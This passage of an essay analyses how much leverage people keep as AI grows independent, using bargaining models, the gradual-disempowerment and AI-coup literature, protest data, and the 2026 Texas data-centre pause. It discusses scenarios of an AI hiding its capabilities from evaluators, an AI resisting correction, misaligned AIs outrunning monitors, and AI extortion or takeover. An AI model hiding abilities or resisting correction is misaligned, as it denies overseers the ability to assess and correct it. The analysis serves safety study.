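Mohseni also considers what happens when several groups of people can supply what the AI needs. Suppose each group would have a welfare of 0.32 without a deal. If one group asks for 0.60, another can win the contract by asking for 0.55, a third by asking for 0.50, and so on until no group gets more than 0.32. This happens even if the AI could produce nothing without the input. To get more than that, a group needs to control a chokepoint, an input whose suppliers the AI cannot replace or play off against each other.

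In one computed example, the 5 per cent of the population who control the chokepoint stay above their pre-AI welfare without any alignment until the AI is 92 per cent independent. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to do so when the AI is only half independent. The gap comes from Mohseni's assumption that the others have less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict. If they had the same bargaining power as the small group and only as much to lose, they would need no alignment at that point.

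Competition can also raise people's share, to a maximum of 1 − θ, if several AIs bid for their help. The AI's bargaining power then becomes irrelevant, but 1 − θ still shrinks to nothing as AI stops needing people. Copies of one model, or several models under one company's control, might also bargain as one instead of competing.

Thompson is more hopeful in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). He imagines an AI that doesn't care about people's welfare, wants the zinc they produce, and is too powerful for any government to punish. If people can move to a rival AI's territory, each AI has a reason to take less from them, much as a Nambikwara chief had to avoid driving families away.

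Thompson argues that a patient AI will tax people who have nowhere to go instead of taking everything from them. Suppose it could either take 40 tonnes of zinc every year or seize 100 tonnes this year, after which discouraged people would produce only 20 tonnes a year for it to take. It does better by taking 40 as long as it values next year's zinc more than three quarters as much as this year's. An AI that does not age should be patient, but Thompson warns that designing AIs to care only about the near future could make them more dangerous.

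He also considers an AI that will get only one chance to take anything. People could then produce just enough to live on, leaving little worth stealing. To get more, the AI would have to pay people for zinc before they produce it.

These results hold only if people's output stays valuable, and Thompson argues from comparative advantage that it would. The last result also requires that people can refuse to produce. Thompson's standard is lower than Mohseni's. An AI that taxes people leaves them just enough to keep them productive, which may be much less than they had before. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning describes a rational slave-owner. Both models therefore imply that an AI's need for people's work would keep it from ruining them, but not that it would have to treat them well.

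### Promises from a party that is getting stronger

AI still needs people, so it may make sense for people to agree on good terms with it now, but it is hard to get a party that is growing stronger to keep its word. Political scientists study this problem in war. War is costly, so both sides should usually prefer a settlement that reflects their relative strength. According to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, the political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons why rational states sometimes fight anyway. They may hide or exaggerate their strength, and they may be unable to commit to a settlement.

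An invented dispute shows how the second reason works. Two countries both want a territory that will yield 100 coins a year for ten years. A war would give the winner all of it and cost each side 100 coins. The declining country has a 60 per cent chance of winning this year but only a 20 per cent chance from next year on. Fighting now is worth

0.6 × 1,000 − 100 = 500 coins

to it on average. A promise of 55 coins a year, or 550 in total, would be better. The rising country would also gain, because it would keep 450 coins, compared with an average of 300 from war.

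But by next year, the declining country could expect only

0.2 × 900 − 100 = 80 coins

from fighting over what remains. The rising country could then cut its payments to little more than 80 coins in total. Even if it hands over all 100 coins this year, the declining country will end up with about 180. So the declining country attacks now, although both would have been better off if the promise had been believable. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) treats this as a well-known result and cites Fearon and Robert Powell for it.

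In Mohseni's version, people are the declining party. They can halt the development of more capable and independent AI and keep today's terms, or continue and bargain again later from a weaker position. They halt if they expect the later deal to be worse than today's, even when continuing could make both sides better off. A binding promise from the AI would solve this, but the AI might later outwit whoever enforces it. Mohseni concludes that such a promise is most likely to work if people secure it while they still have leverage.

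Moderate alignment does not necessarily make people less likely to halt AI development that could benefit both sides. In a worked example, people did so in 65 per cent of the possible futures when the AI was unaligned, and in 86 per cent when its alignment was 0.8. A moderately aligned AI already treats people very well while they are strong, so they have more to lose by letting it become independent. These wasteful halts disappeared only when alignment was above about 0.995.

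People also need to know when to halt an AI. Suppose they would stop any AI that they knew to be highly capable, and being allowed to continue is worth 100 to the AI. If evaluators catch 30 per cent of the AIs that hide their abilities, hiding is worthwhile whenever the AI loses less than 70 by doing it. An aligned AI that values continuing has the same reason to hide as a misaligned one, so people learn nothing about an AI's alignment from finding that it hid its abilities. Hiding is worthwhile only if highly capable AIs are fairly rare, because if they were common, people would not trust an apparently weak AI enough to let it continue.

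Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that both of Fearon's problems are especially likely to arise between people and AI. An AI's abilities are hard to measure, how it works is hard to understand, and it analyses information differently from people. The two sides may therefore disagree about who would win a conflict, and each may hold out for terms the other thinks unreasonable.

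### An AI that needs nobody

In the model, people fare worst once θ reaches 1. An AI that does not need people, does not care about them and has nothing to fear from them loses output on every unit of resources it leaves them. Barnett (2024) proposed legal rights for AIs in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, and in the discussion below the essay he argued that people might be fairly safe even when they matter little to the economy. As people lose influence, AIs will find it easier to harm them but will also have less reason to do so. Few of us think of hunter-gatherers as an obstacle to our plans, though we might if they controlled the world's main governments.

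Barnett recognised that people often harm wild animals without seeing them as a threat, just by clearing forests or building roads. He gave three reasons why AIs might treat people better than people treat wild animals. People can negotiate, trade and make agreements, which animals can't. AIs may develop norms against harming less capable agents, because each of them could one day be the less capable one. And people might enhance their abilities, perhaps even by moving their minds onto computers.

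The comparison with hunter-gatherers is less reassuring if the stronger side wants what they have. The peoples in Hume's example of Europeans in the Americas could also talk, trade and make treaties, but the settlers wanted their land. Mohseni accepts Barnett's point for an AI that can get everything it wants without taking anything from people. People would then keep what they had, though the relationship would no longer be a mutualism. Mohseni and Barnett disagree mainly about whether an independent AI would want the land, energy and materials that people use.

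Barnett also relied on Fearon's point that rational parties can usually find a settlement they both prefer to war. One commenter objected that such a settlement may amount to extortion. An AI might threaten to release a disease unless people paid it, and they would be right to pay, but it or another AI could demand more five minutes later. As the AIs had less to lose from war, their offers would get worse, until they offered only a painless death. Barnett replied that extortion would probably not leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would make the economy so much larger. He expected people to have something like a comfortable retirement, though he admitted that he had not fully defended this view.

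In the model, Barnett's reply depends on how productive AI makes resources in people's hands. Suppose a fully independent AI would lose 2 per cent of its output in a conflict with people. It would then give them up to 2 per cent of the resources to avoid one. If s is still 5, this would leave people with a welfare of at most 0.10, compared with 0.63 before AI, and they might accept because a conflict would be even worse. But if AI has made resources 100 times as productive in people's hands, 2 per cent would give them a welfare of 0.86, and they would need only 1 per cent to be as well off as before AI.

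So a small concession could be enough for people to live well, if they get better at using resources faster than they lose the ability to harm the AI. Mohseni doubts that this can go on indefinitely, because people will always need some land, food and energy. Barnett's optimism also depends on the AI making the concession. If people couldn't harm the AI, economic growth would make them easier to support but wouldn't give an uncaring AI any reason to support them.

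### How much would the AI have to care?

Once people have no leverage, only the AI's alignment can keep them above their pre-AI welfare. Moving a small amount of resources to people costs the AI some of its own output, which it weights by 1 − α, and adds to people's welfare, which it weights by α. In the example with s = 5, a fully independent AI with all the bargaining power leaves people better off than before only if α is greater than

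κ / (κ + 1.84)

where 1.84 is how fast people's welfare rises with their share at x_h. The required alignment is about 0.35 when κ is 1, 0.84 when κ is 10, and 0.98 when κ is 100. An AI that can do more with each unit of resources gives up more by leaving it to people, so it has to care about them more. The exact numbers have little meaning, because they depend on the units in which we measure each side's payoff, but the requirement approaches 1 as κ grows whatever the units.

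This result depends more than the others on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that the value the AI gets from more resources grows without limit compared with what people would get from them. If an AI's goal had an upper limit, or if s rose as fast as κ, the required alignment would stay well below 1. In Mohseni's tests, 42 per cent of the combinations required an alignment between 0.9 and 0.9999 when the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, compared with none when it didn't.

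People may want the power to correct an AI as well as a comfortable life for themselves. Mohseni finds that this power requires some alignment even if the AI's goal has a limit, because an AI that values its goal has a reason to resist correction. The better correction works, the more the AI has to care about people to accept it.

The necessary alignment also has to last. Developers copy some versions of an AI and retire others, and Mohseni assumes that versions which keep more resources spread faster. An aligned AI that leaves people 20 per cent of the resources keeps 80 per cent. If monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and take away 30 per cent of what those AIs have, a misaligned AI keeps 85 per cent on average, so misaligned versions gradually take over. Monitors can prevent this only if the average penalty exceeds the 20 per cent that aligned AIs give away.

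If the monitors are themselves AIs, misaligned versions weaken the monitoring as they spread. Suppose aligned monitors would catch 80 per cent of misaligned AIs and take half of what those AIs have. Misaligned AIs then die out if they start as less than half of the population, but take over if they start as more than half. These results depend on AIs being able to keep and reinvest what they gain. At present, developers decide which models to copy, and customers can leave a model that behaves badly. Mohseni also counts losing customers as a penalty.

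### Weighing the assumptions

The model contains no data about AI, so its conclusions are only as reliable as its assumptions. Mohseni assumes, rather than derives, that AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable. Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about how quickly this will happen. If new kinds of human work keep appearing, θ may never get close to 1, and the results about independent AI would not apply. The results about bargaining power would still apply, because an AI can insist on favorable terms even from people it needs.

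Most of the results also treat AI as a single party and people as another. Treating AI as one party makes the results too pessimistic, because AIs that competed with each other would offer more for human help. But the results are also too optimistic, because billions of people who can undercut one another have less leverage than a united population.

A less obvious assumption is that people work as well on the smallest share that sustains them as on a larger one. The figure of 0.39 holds only if people stay fully productive on 10 per cent of the resources, half of what they need to be as well off as before. If they worked well only with 20 per cent, even an AI with all the bargaining power would give them that much, and their welfare would stay at 0.63. It is plausible that people need the larger share to do careful work, which slave owners found hard to obtain by force, but less so that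 they need it to carry boxes of parts between robots.

Mohseni makes six recommendations for the period while people still have leverage:

1. Measure how much of the labour, chips and power that AI needs still requires people, as well as what AI can do.
2. Preserve people's ability to impose costs on AI if bargaining fails.
3. Build ways of binding AI to future terms while people can still halt its development.
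4. Do not base the decision to halt on capability alone, since this gives capable AIs a reason to hide what they can do.
5. Make the expected penalty for a misaligned AI at least as large as the share that aligned AIs leave to people, and choose monitors from outside the AIs they monitor.
6. When deciding who should control computing power, ask who would benefit from the leverage as well as whether it would make AI safer.

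The first is worthwhile even for someone who rejects the rest of the model, because Cotra and Lee could settle part of their disagreement with such measurements. The second carries a risk. Once AI no longer needs people, their ability to do damage may be the only thing restraining it, but that ability also gives it a reason to disarm them. The model leaves this risk out because the damage people can do is a fixed number in it, which the AI cannot reduce by striking first.

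## If governments and companies need fewer people, what hold does the public keep?

Governments and companies may stop needing most people long before any AI can manage without people. If every AI reliably did what its owner asked, a state could use AI for work it now needs citizens to do, and a company could use it to replace its staff. Some people would still control the AI, but most of the public would lose whatever leverage their work had given them.

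### What states need from their citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their institutions in this way without any AI rebelling. They started from the claim that governments and markets serve people fairly well, but not automatically. People steer these institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The institutions also serve people because they cannot run without them, which Kulveit and colleagues thought might matter even more. This dependence is easy to overlook because no country has yet been able to run without people.

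| What the state needs | How this restrains it | What might replace it |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers and taxpayers** | Education and freedom make people more productive, which raises revenue | Taxes on the profits of AI companies |
| **Soldiers and police** | They can refuse orders, or let others overthrow the government | Surveillance and autonomous weapons |
| **Officials and judges** | They use their own judgement when they apply the law | AI systems that draft laws and decide cases |
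| **General compliance** | Most people have to obey the law and pay taxes of their own accord | Cheap monitoring of everyone |

Kulveit and colleagues use oil states as an example of what happens when a government needs its citizens less. An oil ruler still needs soldiers and officials, but AI could replace them too.

Nobody would have to plan this. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, gave the example of surgery in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. Once machines operate on patients more safely than people do, he said, a hospital that let a human surgeon operate would seem reckless, even if everyone liked human surgeons. Governments would be under similar pressure, because a country that kept people in its army and ministries might fall behind one that replaced them.

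Kulveit and colleagues distinguished relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may become richer and safer while their influence shrinks. Crime falls, public services improve and elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to write laws that few people can understand. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The milder outcome could lead to the worse one, because a state that no longer needs its citizens loses little by taking away their rights.

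Voters could make the government tax AI companies and share out the money, for instance. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can also influence the government and voters. Those that grow rich by replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying and on changing public opinion.

In a closely related argument about investment, Drago and Laine (2025) held in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organisations look after people either because it is profitable or because those people affect the organisations' hold on power. Suppose a state spends 100,000 coins on a child's education, which leads the child to pay 150,000 more in tax later. The state gains 50,000. If AI lowers graduates' earnings until the extra tax is only 20,000, the state loses 80,000. Some people reply that parents will always want human teachers, but Drago and Laine answered that somebody still has to fund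 the school.

They also suggested how to tell whether the curse is taking hold. In 2022, company taxes supplied an average of 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If AI companies and their customers supplied similar shares elsewhere, governments would rely much less on taxing people's wages. As Norway shows, a high share does not by itself mean that a government treats its people badly.

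### Is it need that protects people?

Duvenaud argued that Western states have treated their citizens well for the past two or three centuries because they needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. This is hard to accept as a general rule, since Russian landowners and slave-owning planters treated the people they needed brutally.

His more specific claim, that freedom and private property had been the most effective way to produce growth, is easier to defend. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that liberal democracy appeared around the time of the Industrial Revolution and probably got a further boost from office work, which requires education. Careful, skilled work is hard to obtain by force, so states that depended on it had a reason to keep people willing to do it.

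If that is right, people could lose this protection well before they lose their jobs. If AI did the skilled work and people carried boxes between robots, the economy would still need human labour, but the government would have less reason to educate people or leave them free.

Pensioners are a difficult case for the argument. They do little paid work and cost the state a great deal, yet democracies tend to treat them well because they vote. A defender could reply that the state needs workers and soldiers, who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. Nobody knows whether votes would protect people as well in a country where hardly anyone was needed.

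Drago and Laine accepted that established democracies such as Norway have escaped the political harm oil does elsewhere. But they thought few countries were as well governed and doubted that others could catch up quickly.

Duvenaud was less confident that even established democracies would last. If people's only income came from the state, he argued, they could get ahead only through political campaigning, and many would become full-time activists. Governments would then face constant pressure from rival groups and have more reason to disempower them all. This is speculation about a situation no democracy has been in, but people could in this way become more troublesome to a government as they became less useful to it.

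A ruler's fear of revolt can protect people the ruler does not need. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine described, compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman expanded its public services rapidly, and deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, a small group around the president kept the money, and infant deaths fell only from 263 per thousand to 109. To explain the difference, Eibl and Hertog argued that rulers provide welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt.

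Drago and Laine did not expect the threat of revolt to work against a ruler with advanced AI. Surveillance could reveal a revolt before it began, and autonomous drones could defeat it. They added that a ruler who had made concessions under threat could later return to repression.

Other objections concern whether people will stop being needed at all. Duvenaud agreed with economists that comparative advantage could leave people employable at some wage. But the supervision and risks that come with hiring someone can cost more than the work is worth. He noted that few firms would want to hire 12-year-olds, even for a dollar an hour. Wiblin thought economists had good reasons to expect mass unemployment to take a long time to arrive, but that this would only delay the problem.

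Wiblin also asked why people would let any of this happen if they had trustworthy AI advisers to warn them. Duvenaud called this the biggest reason for hope, but he had two doubts. People often see a disaster coming and still fail to stop it, as with the First World War, because stopping it requires many of them to act together. Governments also might not allow the public to have such advisers. A government already has good reason to stop AI from helping terrorists, and it might also stop AI from helping people organise a very effective protest.

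### When soldiers refuse

La Boétie argued that a tyrant needs other people to watch and act for him. Protest movements have often won by getting some of those people to stop helping.

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared major violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, and found that 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019) gives the number of campaigns as 323.

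Part of the explanation was that soldiers and officials are more likely to desert a government when its opponents are unarmed. They may be reluctant to shoot people who threaten nobody. Changing sides is also safer, because an armed group might kill or torture a soldier who surrenders to it. A nonviolent movement can therefore restrain a ruler by winning over the people he needs.

Chenoweth (2020) extended the data to 2019 in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, counting 628 campaigns to remove a government or win independence, of which 565 had ended. A campaign counted as successful if it achieved its aim within a year of its peak.

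| | Nonviolent | Violent |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeded, 1900–2019** | 51% | 26% |
| **Partly succeeded** | 16% | 12% |
| **Failed** | 33% | 61% |
| **Succeeded, since 2010** | Under 34% | 8% |

In Serbia in 2000, security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators. In South Africa, many white business owners came to support the movement against apartheid after strikes, boycotts and international sanctions. But in Syria from 2011, Bashar al-Assad could still use his army and chemical weapons against civilians, and the country fell into civil war.

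People may choose peaceful methods where they expect them to work, so these figures do not prove that a violent movement would have done better by giving up violence. But Chenoweth reported that nonviolent campaigns still did far better after allowing for the type of government, its military strength and how repressive it was.

Nonviolent campaigns succeeded about 65 per cent of the time in the 1990s, so the decline since 2010 is large. Governments may have become better at handling protest, for example by sending in agents to divide movements or provoke them into violence. Chenoweth gave more weight to changes in the movements themselves. The average campaign's peak participation fell from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent after 2010. Movements had also come to rely on demonstrations and to neglect strikes and mass disobedience.

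Strikers put pressure on a government by withholding work that it or its supporters need. Demonstrators withhold little, so much of their influence depends on how soldiers, officials and business owners respond to them. Automated workplaces would weaken strikes, while automated police and armies would weaken both strikes and demonstrations, because a government could send machines against strikers and demonstrators.

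### Replacing people who might refuse

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argued that AI could remove the check that soldiers and officials place on anyone trying to seize power. Such a person has always needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse or warn others. A president or general who could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him would not need their cooperation. They also warned that developers might build secret loyalties into systems that governments then adopt, or that a few people might have exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

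Even partial automation of an army can take away much of its soldiers' leverage. Suppose a ruler has 10,000 soldiers and needs 4,000 of them to clear the streets. He fails if more than 6,000 refuse. If drones can do three quarters of the work, he needs only 1,000 soldiers and fails only if more than 9,000 refuse. He can also pick the 1,000 he trusts most.

Duvenaud thought that the public would probably lose influence gradually first, and that a coup might follow once machines did much of the military's work. If so, people who wait for an obvious attempt to seize power may find that machines have already replaced the soldiers who could have refused to take part.

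A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, because he could not easily use people to control the AI while using the AI to control people. If the AI had goals of its own, it might take power for itself. A ruler who replaces soldiers with AI therefore still depends on a few systems and whoever builds and maintains them, but no longer on thousands of people who might refuse. This risk might make a cautious ruler hesitate, but it would not give the public any more influence over him.

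### What permits and votes supply

The belief that a government has a right to rule, which Hume included under "opinion", is now usually called legitimacy. It saves those who have it a great deal of trouble. A permit lets a company build without fighting its neighbours or the police. Courts will enforce the contracts that bring in its customers' money. Officials and soldiers accept an elected leader's claim to office even if they voted for someone else.

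Governments especially need legitimacy when force is expensive. Suppose a country has a million taxpayers and enough inspectors to pursue 10,000 of them a year. If 1 per cent refuse to pay, the inspectors can pursue them all. If 20 per cent refuse, the inspectors can pursue only one in twenty, and others will soon see that refusing is fairly safe. The government therefore needs most people to think its taxes are acceptable. If AI could cheaply pursue all 200,000, the government would need the public's agreement much less.

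Someone with automated weapons and an automated workforce could in principle take land and electricity without a permit, and would not need customers' money to pay staff. He might still want recognition from others with comparable power, such as foreign governments and rival companies, because a fight with them would do him serious harm. But he would not have to treat the public well to get that recognition.

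No government or company can currently do without the cooperation of others. Companies that want to build large AI systems need land, water and electricity in places where governments can stop them, and in August 2026 the governor of Texas did so.

Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that on 3 August Greg Abbott told regulators not to connect new data centres to the state's main grid until they had completed an audit. Developers would have to disclose their financing, their ownership, their use of power and water, and what they were doing about noise, traffic and other effects on neighbours. Earlier in the summer he had told regulators to make data centres pay for their own electrical infrastructure.

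The companies needed these connections badly. More than 1,800 projects were seeking one (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). Large users had asked for 474 gigawatts in total, about 90 per cent of it for data centres. The most Texas had ever used at one time was 91 gigawatts.

Abbott's leverage came from the companies' need, not from any threat of harm. Public opinion probably influenced him, since data centres had critics across the political spectrum and an election for governor was due in November.

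It is less clear how much the companies will concede. Industry leaders praised the audit, while policy watchers questioned whether it would do much to slow the growth of data centres (Cobler, 2026, *Data center audit lacks specifics*). The audit was to cover up to 300 projects, several of which the grid operator had already planned to audit (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). Companies with serious plans may have been pleased to see regulators remove weaker projects from the queue.

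The pause might not apply in about 50 counties outside the main grid, or to data centres that generate all their own power, according to the National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). A further order made the pause harder to avoid. Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing any permits for data centres until the audit was complete, and to report on its decisions by 19 October, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers*.

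Developers can also go to another state, so a single state can set conditions only up to the point where it becomes cheaper to build elsewhere. Texas competes with other places for investment, and Abbott wrote in his letter that he wanted to keep the jobs and growth that data centres bring. States would have much more leverage if they set similar conditions together.

The pause shows that a government can still make AI companies wait, but it is weaker evidence that the public can make them change course, because the governor held the leverage. People who object to data centres share that leverage only while he needs their votes more than he wants the investment.

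### The people who build AI

The staff of AI companies are among the few people whose individual refusal might matter. Technology companies have long made concessions to scarce workers. Drago and Laine mention high salaries, stock options, free meals from a top chef and a laundry service. A laundry service earns a company little directly, but it may keep an employee from leaving for a competitor.

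These concessions, like the rewards La Boétie's tyrant gave his helpers, need not benefit anyone else. Staff who want to change how their employer treats the public have to use their leverage for that purpose and may have to give up some of their own rewards.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter from AI company staff, raises the question of how much they could achieve. Staff can sign a letter without withholding any work, so its influence on an employer depends partly on whether the employer thinks they might go further, and partly on whether the letter embarrasses the company in front of customers and governments.

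Leaving is an effective way for engineers to get better pay, because rivals will offer it. It does less to slow AI development, since engineers who join a rival take their skills with them. If staff at one company refused to do some kind of work, a competitor could gain from doing it, so staff at several companies would have to refuse together while they were still hard to replace. Drago and Laine added that programmers' bargaining power might already be falling as AI gets better at programming.

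### Can AI manufacture consent?

A company that needs a town's approval for a data centre could win it by making the building quieter or paying for a new power line. It could also try to persuade residents to accept the original plan. If persuasion is cheaper, the company has little reason to concede anything, even though it needs their consent. Persuasion then has the same effect on leverage as force, because the strong party gets what it needs without offering the weak one better terms.

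Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well AI and skilled humans persuade people. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the studies of political attitudes, participants rated how much they agreed with a British policy position on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI that argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. Others chatted with an AI about something unrelated, to show how much ratings changed without persuasion.

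The human persuaders had strong incentives and, in some cases, a lot of help. The best laypeople had won a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours of paid time on research and could win up to £1,000.

| Persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
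| **Ordinary laypeople** | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| **Professional canvassers** | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| **Best laypeople** | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| **Elite debaters** | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| **Elite debaters after coaching** | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. It may have helped them slightly, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Of the people who initially disagreed with the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of people.

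AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can write. It replied in less than a second with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of factual claims in each conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and AI did no better than the coached debaters.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information, so it is hard to treat the resulting agreement as informed consent.

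The researchers also tested whether AI could persuade people to give away money. After a conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21 pence.

Most of the effect on attitudes wore off. In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations.

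A short-lived change could still decide a vote on a data centre if the conversations took place the week before. But a government would not gain lasting acceptance of its rule unless people kept talking to the AI. The participants had agreed to take a paid survey, and many people would not spend fifteen minutes reading a stranger's arguments about policy. The study also did not test whether AI can make people accept things that plainly hurt them, such as losing their income or their vote.

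Opponents of a company or government could use AI too. Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that cheap AI persuasion might help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. But they noted that an AI's developers can decide which positions it will argue for. Even if everyone had equal access to the same systems, the developers could still influence who won.

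## Can people keep AI dependent on them by design?

How much AI needs people depends partly on what people choose to build, sell and allow. If being needed protects people, they could try to make that need last. Four proposals would help keep AI dependent on people, though not all were intended to.

| | What people could withhold | Who would withhold it | Main cost | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
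| **AI that complements workers** | Their work | Workers | Savings that employers give up | Cheap machines that can do the whole job |
| **Control of chips and data centres** | Computing power | Governments and a few companies | Slower growth, and power in few hands | Other suppliers, or software that needs fewer chips |
| **Required human steps** | Labour or approval | The people the law names | Wages and delay | Repeal, evasion or competition from elsewhere |
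| **Rights for AI to trade** | Future trade | Anyone who trades with AI | Owners' control over their AI systems | People having nothing to sell that AI wants |

### AI that complements workers

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson made the economic case for the first proposal. He argued that when machines imitate people and can replace them, workers lose bargaining power to the machines' owners. If machines instead help people do new things, people's work becomes more valuable. In a passage Mohseni quotes, he wrote that people then "remain indispensable for value creation" and keep their influence in politics as well as at work. He was writing about workers and employers, not an AI with goals of its own.

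Brynjolfsson thought that engineers, employers and governments all had too much reason to prefer replacing workers with machines. One reason is that wages are often taxed more heavily than machines. Suppose an hour of a worker's time costs an employer 10 coins in wages and 2.5 in tax, while a machine could do the same work for 11 coins untaxed. The employer buys the machine, although the worker is cheaper before tax. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson proposed in *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023) that governments tax labor and machines equally and pay for research on tools that complement workers.

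Equal taxes would save this worker's job, but only until the machine's price fell below 10 coins. Tools that can only complement people are also hard to design. An AI system that suggests diagnoses may let a nurse do some of a doctor's work, which makes the nurse more valuable and the doctor easier to replace. Anthropic's staff has grown while Claude has taken over more of the work, so AI can increase the demand for people without anyone requiring it to. But Claude's agents spend most of their time waiting for those people, which gives the company a strong reason to find ways to avoid the wait.

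### Chips and data centres

Computing power is easier to control than the way employers use software. An AI can copy its own program in moments but not the chips it runs on. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that chips suit regulation because officials can detect them, count them and keep them from particular users, and because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones.

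*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) includes control over AI chips in a plan for national security. It compares chips to uranium, which governments have long kept from terrorists and hostile states. Governments would monitor shipments, keep inventories, stop smuggling and use features built into the chips to check their location. The plan relies on other people's need for chips, but the same controls would also hamper an AI that had escaped its developers and sought more computing power.

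Withholding new chips works slowly. If chips last six years, a data centre would still have about five sixths of them running a year after deliveries stopped. Cutting off the electricity works at once, but someone has to be willing to shut down a data centre that customers already use. Texas's pause in August 2026 applied to data centres waiting for a grid connection, not to those already running.

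Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also expected states to threaten each other's data centres. If one state seemed close to using AI to dominate the rest, its rivals could sabotage the project by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by bombing the site. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It restrains a state through fear rather than dependence, because the rivals supply nothing that the state would miss.

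Whoever controls the chips gets the leverage, which a government could use to protect the public or a company to enrich its shareholders. Mohseni therefore treats control of computing as a second alignment problem, in which everyone else depends on how much the people in control care about their welfare. Sastry, Heim and colleagues also warned that badly designed controls could centralise power.

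A chokepoint also gives those who depend on it a reason to find a way round it, as Emerson's balancing operations would lead us to expect. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want the United States to make its own advanced chips, because its supply depends on Taiwan and a conflict there could cut it off. A country cut off by export controls has the same reason to build chip factories, and each new factory weakens the controls. An AI could also make its software more efficient to get more done with the chips it has.

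### Steps that the law reserves for people

A law can make people necessary even when a machine could do the work. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, when a system identifies someone at a distance, for instance by their face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for police, border and asylum work. The rule is meant to prevent mistakes, but it also creates a job that AI cannot legally do.

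Companies will want to drop human checks as AI improves. For example, a bank might use AI to assess loans and pay a person 4 coins to check each assessment. A bad assessment costs the bank 100 coins if it is missed, and the checker catches them all. The checks therefore save the bank money only while more than 4% of the AI's assessments are bad.

| Bad assessments per 100 loans | Saved by checking, per loan | Cost of checking, per loan | Gain from dropping the check |
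|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| **2** | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| **0.5** | 0.5 | 4 | 3.5 |

A law requiring banks to keep the checker gets harder to enforce as the AI improves. When five in every hundred of the AI's loan assessments are bad, the bank needs the checker and no law is necessary. At two per hundred, a rival that drops the check saves 2 coins a loan and can charge its customers less. If the law requires the check and inspectors discover one in every 50 unchecked loans, the fine has to exceed 100 coins to make cheating unprofitable. At half a bad assessment per hundred, dropping the check saves 3.5 coins a loan, so the fine has to exceed 175.

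While banks obey the rule, checkers have more leverage than their work alone would give them, because a bank that would lose very little money by leaving a loan unchecked loses the whole loan if nobody will sign. The bank can still ignore one stubborn checker if others are available, or give each checker too much to do. Someone who has to approve 1,000 loans in an eight-hour day has less than 29 seconds for each and will probably approve nearly all of them, so the public gets very little oversight even though the bank has its signatures.

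Such rules can last a long time when competitors can't do the work elsewhere. New Jersey banned drivers from filling their own tanks in 1949 and kept the ban for decades after most other states had dropped theirs. The attendants never had to compete with self-service pumps overseas because petrol stations have to be near their customers, whereas software can move much more easily.

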